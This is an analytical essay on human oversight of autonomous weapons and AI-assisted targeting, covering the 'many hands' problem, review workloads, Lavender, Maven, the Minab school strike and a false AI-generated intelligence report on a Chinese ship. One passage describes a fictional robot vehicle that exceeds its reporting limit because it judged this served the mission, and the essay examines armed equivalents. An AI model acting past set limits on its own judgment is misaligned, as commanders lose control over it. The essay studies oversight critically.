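Trabucco calls the involvement of so many people in making and using an autonomous weapon the "many hands" problem. The objection is that when control is divided among so many people, none of them may have enough of it. For example, the designers might know that the munition ignores its surroundings, and an intelligence officer might know that refugees have arrived, while the commander knows neither. All of them could do their jobs competently, and still nobody would have both the knowledge and the authority to prevent the strike that follows.

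Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of responsibility always exists, because a hierarchy and a chain of decisions always lead up to the use of a weapon. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. The tracing condition requires that at least one of the people who made those decisions understood enough to answer for the result, and the existence of a chain doesn't show that anyone did.

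A better reply is to assign the parts of control to specific people. Just Security argues that states must specify where, when and by whom judgment is exercised. Devitt suggests, as a possible general rule, that a higher commander must understand the directive for each autonomous capability under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it. For the ten-day order, this could mean that control is still distributed, but one named officer receives reports of civilian movement, knows the munition's limits and can close a box without asking anyone.

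Devitt's rule could also make a commander a scapegoat. Senior leaders would work from a summary of key decision points, and a commander with twenty such summaries might accept responsibility for all of them while understanding few. Even if a court could hold the commander liable, signing without understanding adds little control.

### Can a machine follow a commander's intent?

Mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of their tasks. A lieutenant ordered to destroy radars so that ships can pass would probably hold fire on hearing that the enemy had agreed to let the ships through. The radar hunter would attack anyway, because it only matches signals to a list, which doesn't include the reason for destroying the radars.

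Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They compare the principles of mission command in several Western armies and mark which ones a machine can satisfy. They conclude that a machine can be competent and accept risk but can't take part in mutual trust, although a commander can have confidence in it. Their answer is "yes and no", depending on the context, for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, the principles that distinguish mission command from simply giving orders.

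They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that evacuates an unconscious soldier. The commander describes the aim aloud, chooses one of three routes that the vehicle proposes and tells it to favour concealment over speed. If a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message to the commander fails, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

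Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should, and for an ambulance it probably is, since waiting could kill the patient. But the vehicle went past a reporting limit because it judged that doing so served the mission. An armed version with orders to consult the headquarters before leaving its assigned area would be showing the same initiative if it lost contact and followed a radar truck into a town. Some limits therefore have to bind a weapon whatever it infers about the mission's purpose, and a commander has to mark which ones.

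A defender of command over machines could reply that human subordinates misunderstand orders too, and that software able to interpret ordinary language can handle far more than a list of signals. The issue may be predictability rather than understanding. If a machine reliably did what the commander would have wanted in a wide range of tests, it might not matter whether it understood anything. This reply is strong for foreseeable situations but weaker for mission command, because commanders delegate to deal with events that no one foresaw, and testers are least likely to have included those events.

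Commanders would probably have to give machines more detailed orders than they would give human subordinates. Devitt expects those orders to include many more options and authorised decision paths than a human would want. But Devitt also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. An advance control directive could be too rigid in the same way, and a machine may be less able to abandon its directive than the British troops were to abandon their plan.

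### How many requests can a headquarters handle?

The headquarters could instead put people back in the loop. Suppose that it fits the munitions with a video link and requires approval for every strike. If all 40 fly at once and each finds a possible target every 40 minutes, they send 60 requests an hour. Whether the staff can cope depends on a simple ratio:

Load = requests per hour × hours needed per request ÷ number of operators

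If each request takes four minutes to examine, 60 requests an hour create 240 minutes of work. Three operators have only 180 minutes between them, so the load is 1.33. Each hour they handle 45 requests and fall another 15 behind. After two hours, a new request joins a queue of 30 and waits about 40 minutes, by which time the truck may have gone. Five operators have 300 minutes, which lowers the load to 0.8.

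Because requests arrive in bunches, some have to wait even when the load is below one. In a standard queueing model, with random arrivals and handling times that vary around four minutes, more than half of the requests to the five operators wait, and about one in six waits longer than five minutes. If the crews instead spread the 40 flights evenly over 24 hours, only three or four munitions would be in the air on average. They would send about five requests an hour, which one operator could handle.

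The headquarters can also reduce the load without adding staff or changing the schedule. If the three operators spend 2.4 minutes on each request instead of four, their load also falls to 0.8. The procedure is formally unchanged because a human still approves every strike, but each strike gets 40 percent less attention. The easiest checks to drop are those that rarely reveal a problem, such as looking at what is next to the target.

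The ratio treats people as if they worked at a constant rate, which they don't. Trabucco expects operators to struggle when they supervise a swarm or when a system waits so long that their attention drifts. Devitt adds that people who can't keep up may not intervene even when things go badly, to avoid blame. These concerns are plausible, but neither Trabucco nor Devitt measures how much performance falls as the number of weapons rises.

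How the system handles unanswered requests may matter more than the average wait. With three operators, at least a quarter of requests will go unanswered while the surge lasts. The headquarters loses targets if those requests lapse, but if they go ahead, the weapons attack without approval. In Trabucco's fictional example of this danger, an AI-enabled drone requests approval to strike a vehicle before it enters a residential area. The operator is still deliberating as time runs out, and the drone attacks and kills six noncombatants.

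### Lost links and friendly fire

A headquarters faces the same choice when it loses contact altogether. It can tell its weapons in advance to abort, to carry on under their last orders or to use more discretion, as the evacuation vehicle did. Launch crews can lose contact too. If the government agrees to a ceasefire on the sixth day and jamming cuts off one crew, that crew will keep launching munitions. The headquarters could prevent this by requiring a fresh authorisation for each day's launches, so that a crew that hears nothing stops. The enemy could then halt the campaign by jamming the authorisation. That is a real military disadvantage, but with a weapon that searches by itself, an unwanted halt is usually safer than an unwanted launch.

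Weapons can also interact in ways that nobody planned. Several of the 40 munitions may dive on the same radar if they don't communicate, but communication could spread one false detection to all of them. Any allied unit that brings a similar radar into the area also becomes a target unless someone changes the list.

The shootdowns of friendly aircraft by American Patriot air defence units in 2003 show how such problems combine. On 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery received no identification signal from it. The operators had about a minute to decide. British investigators found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the operators lacked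 a wider picture of air traffic because the battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 Hornet that operators had mistaken for a ballistic missile. The mistake may have happened because the radars of neighbouring Patriot units interfered with one another and created a false track. If so, testing a single unit would not have revealed the problem.

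People were supervising the Patriots in both cases, so their presence alone was not enough. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later noted that roughly 60 Patriot units had operated beneath about 41,000 coalition flights. The units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown. The weapons under the ten-day order would also have many opportunities to fail, though fewer than the Patriots had, and their commander has to account for that risk.

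### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine

Reports from Ukraine suggest that both sides have used drones that no operator could supervise in flight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the unconfirmed Ukrainian test of ten drones near Chasiv Yar, around mid-2024. The drones reportedly killed at least two soldiers. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, their maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said the drones sent back no video and would kill everything they found in the area. His company has not repeated the test.

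If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the test was less controlled than the ten-day order in one respect, because the drones had only a boundary, whereas the radar hunters have a list of targets. Such an instruction could be lawful only if no protected people were inside the boundary, including soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. Without video, the operators could not check this once the drones had left.

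The better-documented case is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Kramer (2026) in *The New York Times*, a small drone heading for a gas station hit a wall and killed a 19-year-old student and two other people. The Insider reports that operators had sent the drone to that gas station, but that AI, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the target in the last stretch of the flight. Meduza (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this and similar drones and found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.

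The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but weaker evidence of how it chose what to hit, and the investigators belong to one side of the war. The case also may not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, because operators who pick a specific gas station may already have selected the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz disagrees, arguing that the operators chose a category of target, not the people who died. Experts cited in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) believe these were the first deaths that Russia had caused without a human in the loop. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, had already attributed attacks on groups of people to another autonomous Russian drone, but it is weak evidence.

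Castellanos-Jankiewicz also points out that when a drone flies without a link, investigators may not be able to establish what its sensors detected. This is an operational problem for a headquarters as well as a legal one, because it can't correct the second day's order without knowing why the first day's drones missed. The Ukrainian and Russian attacks involved only a few drones on short flights, so they offer little evidence about how oversight would work over weeks.

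### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Autonomous Warfare Command would organise such weapons on a much larger scale. Hegseth announced it to junior officers and enlisted leaders on September 30, according to the Associated Press's *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* (2026). *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. In April, DefenseScoop reported that Hegseth was promising only a sub-unified command under an existing combatant command.

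Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reports that Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army, Navy and other services have. DefenseScoop describes a proposed Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command with special authority over testing and evaluation and limited authority to buy equipment. If the Autonomous Warfare Command receives similar powers, one organisation could influence both tiers of control: the design of the weapons and the plans for using them. Its commander would be well placed to know what the weapons can't do. But the people who test the weapons would answer to the person who wants to use them, so an independent check would become more important.

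*Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) describes the new organisation as a functional command, which would be responsible for a type of warfare rather than a region. Regional headquarters are meanwhile building their own forces. In April 2026, US Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, announced a separate Autonomous Warfare Command (*SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). If both kinds of organisation survive, the Pentagon will have to decide which commander signs an order for 400 munitions, which one is told about the refugees, and whether either can cancel the order alone.

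## What happens to human review when software proposes targets by the hundred?

The regional headquarters in the coastal campaign could avoid some of these problems by sending weapons only against targets that a person has approved, but it would then need a steady supply of them. Software can propose targets by the hundred, so the difficulty shifts to the people who have to check them.

### From data to strike

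Armed forces use different names for the steps and don't always take them in the same order, but the process is broadly similar. Suppose a satellite photographs a warehouse ten kilometres from the strait.

1. Analysts or software notice something in the data. Here, an image-recognition program marks two long trucks outside the warehouse as missile transporters.
2. Someone nominates the warehouse as a possible target, in a file that gives its location, its function and the reason for destroying it.
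3. Intelligence analysts vet the nomination, which means checking that the facts in it are right.
4. Planners and lawyers validate it. They ask whether the strike would serve the commander's aims, whether the law and the rules of engagement allow it, and whether the building is on the no-strike list, a register of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. They also estimate the civilian harm and choose a weapon.
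5. A commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the decision, approves the target, and staff give it a place on a ranked list.
6. Reviewers look at it once more before the strike. For targets that the United States plans in advance, they do this 24 to 48 hours ahead, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
7. A unit carries out the strike, and analysts assess what it hit.

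AI can be used at almost every step of targeting. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists target management, planning, computer-vision detections and generative AI among its functions. Albergotti reports that it can suggest targets, rank them and work out the fuel and munitions for a strike, while language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise the relevant documents. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

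American commanders stress that people still take the fifth step. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said during the Iran war that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike and when (Harding 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the process from AI that controls it (Task & Purpose, *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*). That distinction becomes less clear if the officer approving the strike on the warehouse sees only what the software has selected.

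### Decisions that a headquarters makes once

Some of the most important decisions come before any file exists. Suppose 10,000 large vehicles are on the coast, 500 of them missile launchers, and a program scores each from 0 to 100 on how much it resembles a launcher. The headquarters has to choose a cut-off above which a vehicle becomes a nomination. The figures below are invented, but programs of this kind generally behave this way.

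| | Cut-off at 90 | Cut-off at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers nominated | 400 | 470 |
| Other vehicles nominated | 40 | 530 |
| Wrong nominations left if reviewers catch 80% | 8 | 106 |
| Wrong nominations left if reviewers catch 90% | 4 | 53 |

Lowering the cut-off adds 70 launchers and 490 other vehicles to the proposed targets. With equally good reviewers, mistaken strikes rise from 8 to 106. Reviewers who missed half as many errors would still let through 53 mistaken strikes. Whoever chose the cut-off therefore affected the result more than any individual reviewer did.

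The same is true of the rule on civilian harm. If the headquarters allows up to five expected civilian deaths for each launcher, an officer whose file shows an estimate of four has little reason to refuse. If the limit is zero, the officer rejects the same target or refers it to a more senior commander. The definition of the target matters too, because "launcher" could mean only the vehicle that fires the missile, or could also include the trucks that carry spare missiles and their civilian drivers.

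A daily quota can cancel out careful reviewing. Suppose the headquarters wants 100 strikes a day and takes the 100 highest-scoring nominations, but the reviewers reject 30. If the headquarters still insists on 100, staff will replace those 30 with lower-scoring nominations, which are more often wrong, so the review changes which targets the force hits but not how many.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

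The best-known accounts of these choices come from Israel's war in Gaza, where the Israeli military has used at least two systems, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which marks people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 a day. By early November 2023, about four weeks into the next war, the military said it had identified more than 12,000 targets. That would be over 400 a day, although some may have come from older lists.

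Yuval Abraham described Lavender in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine in April 2024, drawing on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, the system learned the characteristics of known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said that the total kept changing with how broadly the military defined a Hamas operative, and that under the broader definitions the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

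The officers said that commanders approved general use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent correct. After that, one officer spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Commanders reportedly allowed strikes that would kill 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior militant commander. Estimates of how many civilians were in a house could be crude. If staff thought that half of a neighbourhood had fled, the program counted a house with ten residents as holding five.

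If the 10 percent error rate held for the entire list, about 3,700 people did not belong on it. The military did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not an estimate of how many people were wrongly killed. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each, the review would take more than 2,300 shifts. Checking the target's sex would miss nearly every case in which the program picked the wrong man.

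The Israeli military rejected much of this account. In a statement to The Guardian, it said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people soldiers could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the definitions in international law and in the military's own, stricter directives. The military also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

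Later reports sometimes omit the Israel Defense Forces' (IDF) denial of what officers said about Lavender. Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, writes that the IDF told journalists it had not thoroughly vetted Lavender's lists, but individual officers said this and the IDF denies it. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, attributes the claims to +972 more carefully. Both sides agree that a system combined intelligence about people and that a human had to confirm each target, but they disagree about whether the system made predictions and what the confirmation involved. A written rule requiring independent examination doesn't show that officers followed it under pressure to produce targets. The accounts of six unnamed officers can't establish how every unit worked, and no outsider has been able to examine the records.

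### Maven and twenty people

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, has become far more general. An official says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to Harper (2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). CSIS reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon moved all oversight of the system to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which had previously shared the job with the agency that analyses satellite imagery.

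Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). In exercises with Maven, the corps estimated that about 20 people could match the output of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had needed more than 2,000.

This is impressive, but it compares an exercise with a war, and it measures how quickly a staff can process targets rather than how many of those targets are correct. Some of the 2,000 people in Iraq were presumably moving data between systems by hand, which can be automated without loss, but others may have noticed mistakes as they did so. The corps also aimed to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

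### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in Iran on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. Suppose that a headquarters had to review that many in 24 hours, with 20 people on duty at all times:

20 people × 24 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 1,000 targets = 28.8 minutes per target

These staffing figures are invented, because the Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the first day's targets or how they divided the work. Each target would get 28.8 minutes of one person's time. If two people had to check every target separately, each would have 14.4 minutes. A reviewer could probably look at a recent image and read a summary in that time, but could not trace each fact in the file to its source.

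The calculation may be too pessimistic for the first day. According to Albergotti, the United States had compiled lists of Iranian targets over decades, so people may have reviewed many of the thousand for far longer before the war. Such preparation helps less as a war goes on. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that American forces had used AI to hit 2,000 distinct targets in 96 hours, and Harding reports 5,500 strikes in 11 days. Both figures average 500 a day, which would give the same 20 people 57.6 minutes for each. That is more time than they would have had on the first day, but more of the targets would be new.

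### The Minab school strike

One of the first day's targets was a building in Minab, in southern Iran, that housed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the conflict monitor Airwars identified by name 157 people who died in the strike, 123 of them children, and puts the total at between 157 and 168. Iranian state media have reported higher figures.

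The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so this account comes mostly from unnamed officials. The school had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The New York Times found that the school had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. But data from the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target, and officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike.

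According to a letter from 25 U.S. senators (2026), which summarises press reports, at least one analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the database staff used to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several times in later years without updating that database. In a separate letter to Hegseth, Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

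There was another chance to save the school just before the war. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that databases carried warnings that some of the intelligence was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. The warnings were part of the platform that staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The no-strike list might also have saved the school, but a former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date, and that cuts to the Pentagon's civilian protection office had stopped updates to it.

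Officials disagree about how much AI contributed to the Minab school strike. Those who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. But according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the investigation had found compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures.

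These accounts are compatible. The wrong label was years old and came from people, so the school could end up on the list without AI misidentifying anything. But AI may have made anyone less likely to question the label by letting a headquarters prepare so many strikes at once. Nobody has shown publicly that this happened with the Minab file. American forces have made similar mistakes without such tools. Crootof (2026) recalls the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and The New York Times compares Minab to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when the CIA used outdated maps.

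The response to the strike has made it harder to learn from. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally do a full review of the intelligence after a notable strike, but Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered one by early July, and that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned while it was still bombing Iran. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review. The investigator submitted a report in April. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), and had apparently still not released it by early December. Without the report, it is also hard to say who might be liable.

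### When every reviewer uses the same database

Several people reviewed the school site at Minab over several years, giving it far more attention than is possible in 28.8 minutes. But the later reviewers seem to have relied on the same record.

Suppose a list contains 100 wrong target nominations. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of them leaves 20, and a second, equally good reviewer who works independently leaves four. But if all 100 are wrong because of the same outdated database, and both reviewers check the nominations against it, every nomination will match and they may catch none. The headquarters could then strike all 100, even if it added more reviewers who also rely on that database.

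Real lists would contain both kinds of error. If 60 of the 100 errors come from the database and 40 from other causes, the first reviewer catches 32 and leaves 68. The second catches about six more and leaves 62, nearly all of them from the database. A third reviewer would add almost nothing, but a different source of information could help a lot. A scan of Iranian business listings turned up the Minab school, according to Reuters reporting that Albergotti cites.

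Software can make reviewers less independent without anyone intending it. If the program that nominated a target also writes the summary and picks the images, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all see evidence the program selected, so their agreement may be closer to one check than three. Automation bias makes this worse. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Gault that people are more likely to trust a system when they are tired, stressed and in a hurry, as soldiers often are.

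Replacing many systems with one has mixed effects. The analyst's remark in 2019 might have reached the targeters if both had used Maven. But an old label can also spread further when everyone uses the same system, and there are fewer other systems to check it against.

### The changes to Maven

After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a secondhand summary of a Bloomberg report, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

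These changes address the right problem because they bring in evidence from outside the original record. But Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. An analyst who accepts its warning about a building has to make sure someone changes the master record, or the building may reappear on the next list. This limit is sensible because software that could rewrite the database could also introduce errors into it.

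A more serious weakness is that the old system had warnings too. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had been told that the intelligence was out of date and went ahead. More warnings would not have changed that decision, and too many could make people quicker to dismiss each one. The headquarters could instead configure the system so that a file with outdated intelligence can't advance until a named officer has looked at a recent image and recorded what it shows. That would slow targeting at the start of a war, when commanders are least willing to accept delays.

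### Harm that adds up

Even a reviewer with good information and enough time judges only a single strike. Suppose the coastal region has eight electricity substations, all of which supply the enemy's radars. Engineers can reroute the supply after losing one substation, so the first strike causes only a short blackout, as do the second and third. By the sixth, the remaining stations can't carry the load, and hospitals and water pumps begin to fail. If eight officers each review one strike in the same week, using a file that describes the grid before the campaign, all eight can reasonably conclude that their own strike will do little harm.

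Small risks also add up, as they did with the 400 radar hunters. An officer might accept a 5 percent chance of killing ten civilians for an important target, but over 1,000 such strikes the expected number of deaths is 500. If a headquarters allows up to 15 civilian deaths per strike, its rule permits as many as 15,000 over 1,000 strikes. The real number would almost certainly be much lower, but nobody applying the rule would have to consider whether 15,000 was acceptable.

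The problem is older than AI, but software speeds up targeting. A campaign that once took months to reach its thousandth target can now reach it in a day, before anyone has counted the people killed in the strike on the first. For this reason, Gisel worries about militaries creating targets faster and then striking them sooner.

A headquarters could deal with this by keeping a running total of expected and confirmed civilian harm and updating every pending file when a strike changes the situation. It could also require the commander to reapprove the campaign once the total passes a set figure. Software would be well suited to the tracking, since no reviewer can remember a thousand earlier strikes. But the total would be only as accurate as the damage assessments behind it.

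### Can software make the checks better?

Supporters argue that these systems could prevent mistakes like the one at Minab. Albergotti points out that the building's new walls and separate entrance were visible from space, and that a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Human reviewers would usually request a detailed computer comparison of old and new images only after noticing something odd. A program could run that comparison for every target on the list every night. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts.

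A program that checks proposed targets could greatly help the invented headquarters with 20 reviewers. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, and the program checks all 1,000 against recent images and public records. It flags 100, of which 80 are wrong. If the reviewers spend all their time on the flagged targets, each target gets 4.8 hours of review instead of 28.8 minutes, and the reviewers would probably catch most of the 80. The other 20 wrong targets would go ahead without fresh human review, so the headquarters would still want people to examine a random sample of the files the program cleared.

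Whether this reduces harm depends on what commanders do with the time they save. If a staff strikes 250 targets and 2 percent are wrong, it makes five mistaken strikes. If software halves the error rate but lets the staff strike 1,000 targets, the number of mistaken strikes doubles to ten. Albergotti thinks automation may eventually prove safer overall but acknowledges that it could produce deadly errors on a large scale.

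The available evidence does not yet show that AI targeting reduces civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, with no sign that the system had made strikes more accurate. This counts against confident claims that AI has already made targeting more humane. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase, if any, Maven caused.

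## Can officers judge the plans and intelligence that AI gives them?

Headquarters staff also use AI to interpret intelligence and draft plans, where one mistake can do more damage than a wrong entry on a target list. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that the military started planning to intercept the ship.

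### The Chinese ship

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format of an intelligence report and circulated it.

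Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and a third source said that military planes were already in the air, according to the passages of CNN's article quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked into the report more closely, found out how the analyst had made it and called off the boarding. One source said the report "almost started a war". That is a guess about how China would have reacted, but boarding a nuclear power's ship on a false accusation would have been dangerous even if no war had followed.

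The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out that CNN did not say what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is unclear whether the chatbot invented the nuclear components, misread an ambiguous manifest entry or repeated an error in its sources. A better chatbot might have avoided the first two mistakes, but not necessarily the third.

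The accounts also leave out what made officials look again. It is therefore unclear whether the military's safeguards worked, though very late, through a routine check before any boarding, or whether the military was lucky that one officer found the report odd.

The Pentagon has not filled these gaps. An official told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Three Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate this incident and the Minab strike, and to find out whether there were other serious undisclosed failures. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the senators' material does not independently establish what happened, so the public account still rests on CNN's sources.

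If those sources are right, the analyst's second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Anyone reading an answer in a chat window knows where it came from, but the same answer formatted as an intelligence report looks like the work of a person who has weighed the evidence. Schuler (2026) makes a similar point in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The officers preparing the boarding could hardly decide how far to trust the chatbot if they didn't know that the analyst had used one. They also couldn't assume that somebody had checked its answer, because, according to CNN's sources, the government has no single standard for verifying AI output.

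Even officers who know that a report came from software need to know how often its alarms are false. Suppose that 10,000 ships pass through a region in a year and ten of them carry nuclear components. A program flags nine of those ten, along with 1 percent of the other 9,990. It raises about 109 alarms, of which nine are true. An officer who hears that the program is "99 percent accurate" might send a boarding party to any of the flagged ships, although more than nine in ten of them carry no nuclear components. Other evidence against a particular ship would raise the chance that its alarm is true, provided that the evidence didn't come from the same program.

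### How AI enters campaign planning

To plan a campaign, a headquarters staff usually study the aim and the enemy, draft several courses of action, test each against what the enemy might do, and compare them for the commander. After the commander chooses, the staff turn the choice into orders. Software can now help with all of this work.

Schuler reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes decision support for everything from campaign planning to strikes. An earlier project, Thunderforge, began in March 2025, when the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI to bring AI agents and simulations into planning at the American headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes another system, MARS, meant to forecast threats in real time and so help predict an enemy's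 courses of action.

In the coastal campaign, a planner might give a language model the commander's aim, a list of available units and the latest intelligence, and ask for ways to reopen the strait. The model can write a plausible outline in seconds, but the outline may rely on a tanker squadron that isn't available or leave out a neighbouring country's refusal to allow overflights. A planner can catch such errors by comparing the outline with known facts. It is harder to notice that the outline is built around the wrong aim, such as destroying launchers when the government only wants ships to pass safely.

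Simulation software can then play out each draft thousands of times, varying factors such as the weather, the accuracy of weapons and the enemy's movements. If ships pass safely in 900 of 1,000 runs, the staff may report a 90 percent chance of success. But that figure depends on assumptions that stay the same in every run. If the enemy has 300 missiles in all 1,000 runs but 600 in reality, another 100,000 runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The commander needs to know which assumptions would change the ranking of the plans, and how sure the intelligence staff are about each one.

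The air tasking order turns the plan into missions for each air unit on a given day, specifying the aircraft, weapons and times. American staffs traditionally take about three days to build one, so they work on several at once. Computers are good at matching hundreds of aircraft with targets, tankers and time slots, but the resulting schedule can hide decisions about harm. Suppose the software assigns the last small bombs to a remote radar because that saves a tanker flight, leaving only large bombs for a launcher near a housing block. The software has saved fuel by increasing the risk to civilians, and an officer who checks only that every target has an aircraft would not see it.

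### Choosing one of three plans

A commander who picks one of three plans makes a real decision, but has no control over the plans that never reached the desk. Suppose software drafts hundreds of plans for the coast, scores them, and shows the commander the best three. Its score is the number of launchers destroyed minus ten for each aircraft lost. These are five of the invented plans:

| Plan | Launchers destroyed | Aircraft lost | Expected civilian deaths | Score |
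|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Strike launchers wherever they appear | 400 | 4 | 300 | 360 |
| B. Strike wherever they appear, but only at night | 390 | 4 | 270 | 350 |
| C. Destroy the radars, then strike launchers | 370 | 3 | 240 | 340 |
| D. Strike launchers only outside towns | 330 | 4 | 40 | 290 |
| E. Escort ships and shoot down missiles | 60 | 1 | 5 | 50 |

The commander sees A, B and C. A commander who cares about civilians would choose C and might reasonably believe it was the humane option. Plan D would destroy almost as many launchers and kill 200 fewer civilians, but the commander doesn't know it exists. If the score also subtracted half a point per civilian death, D would come first with 270 points, ahead of C with 220.

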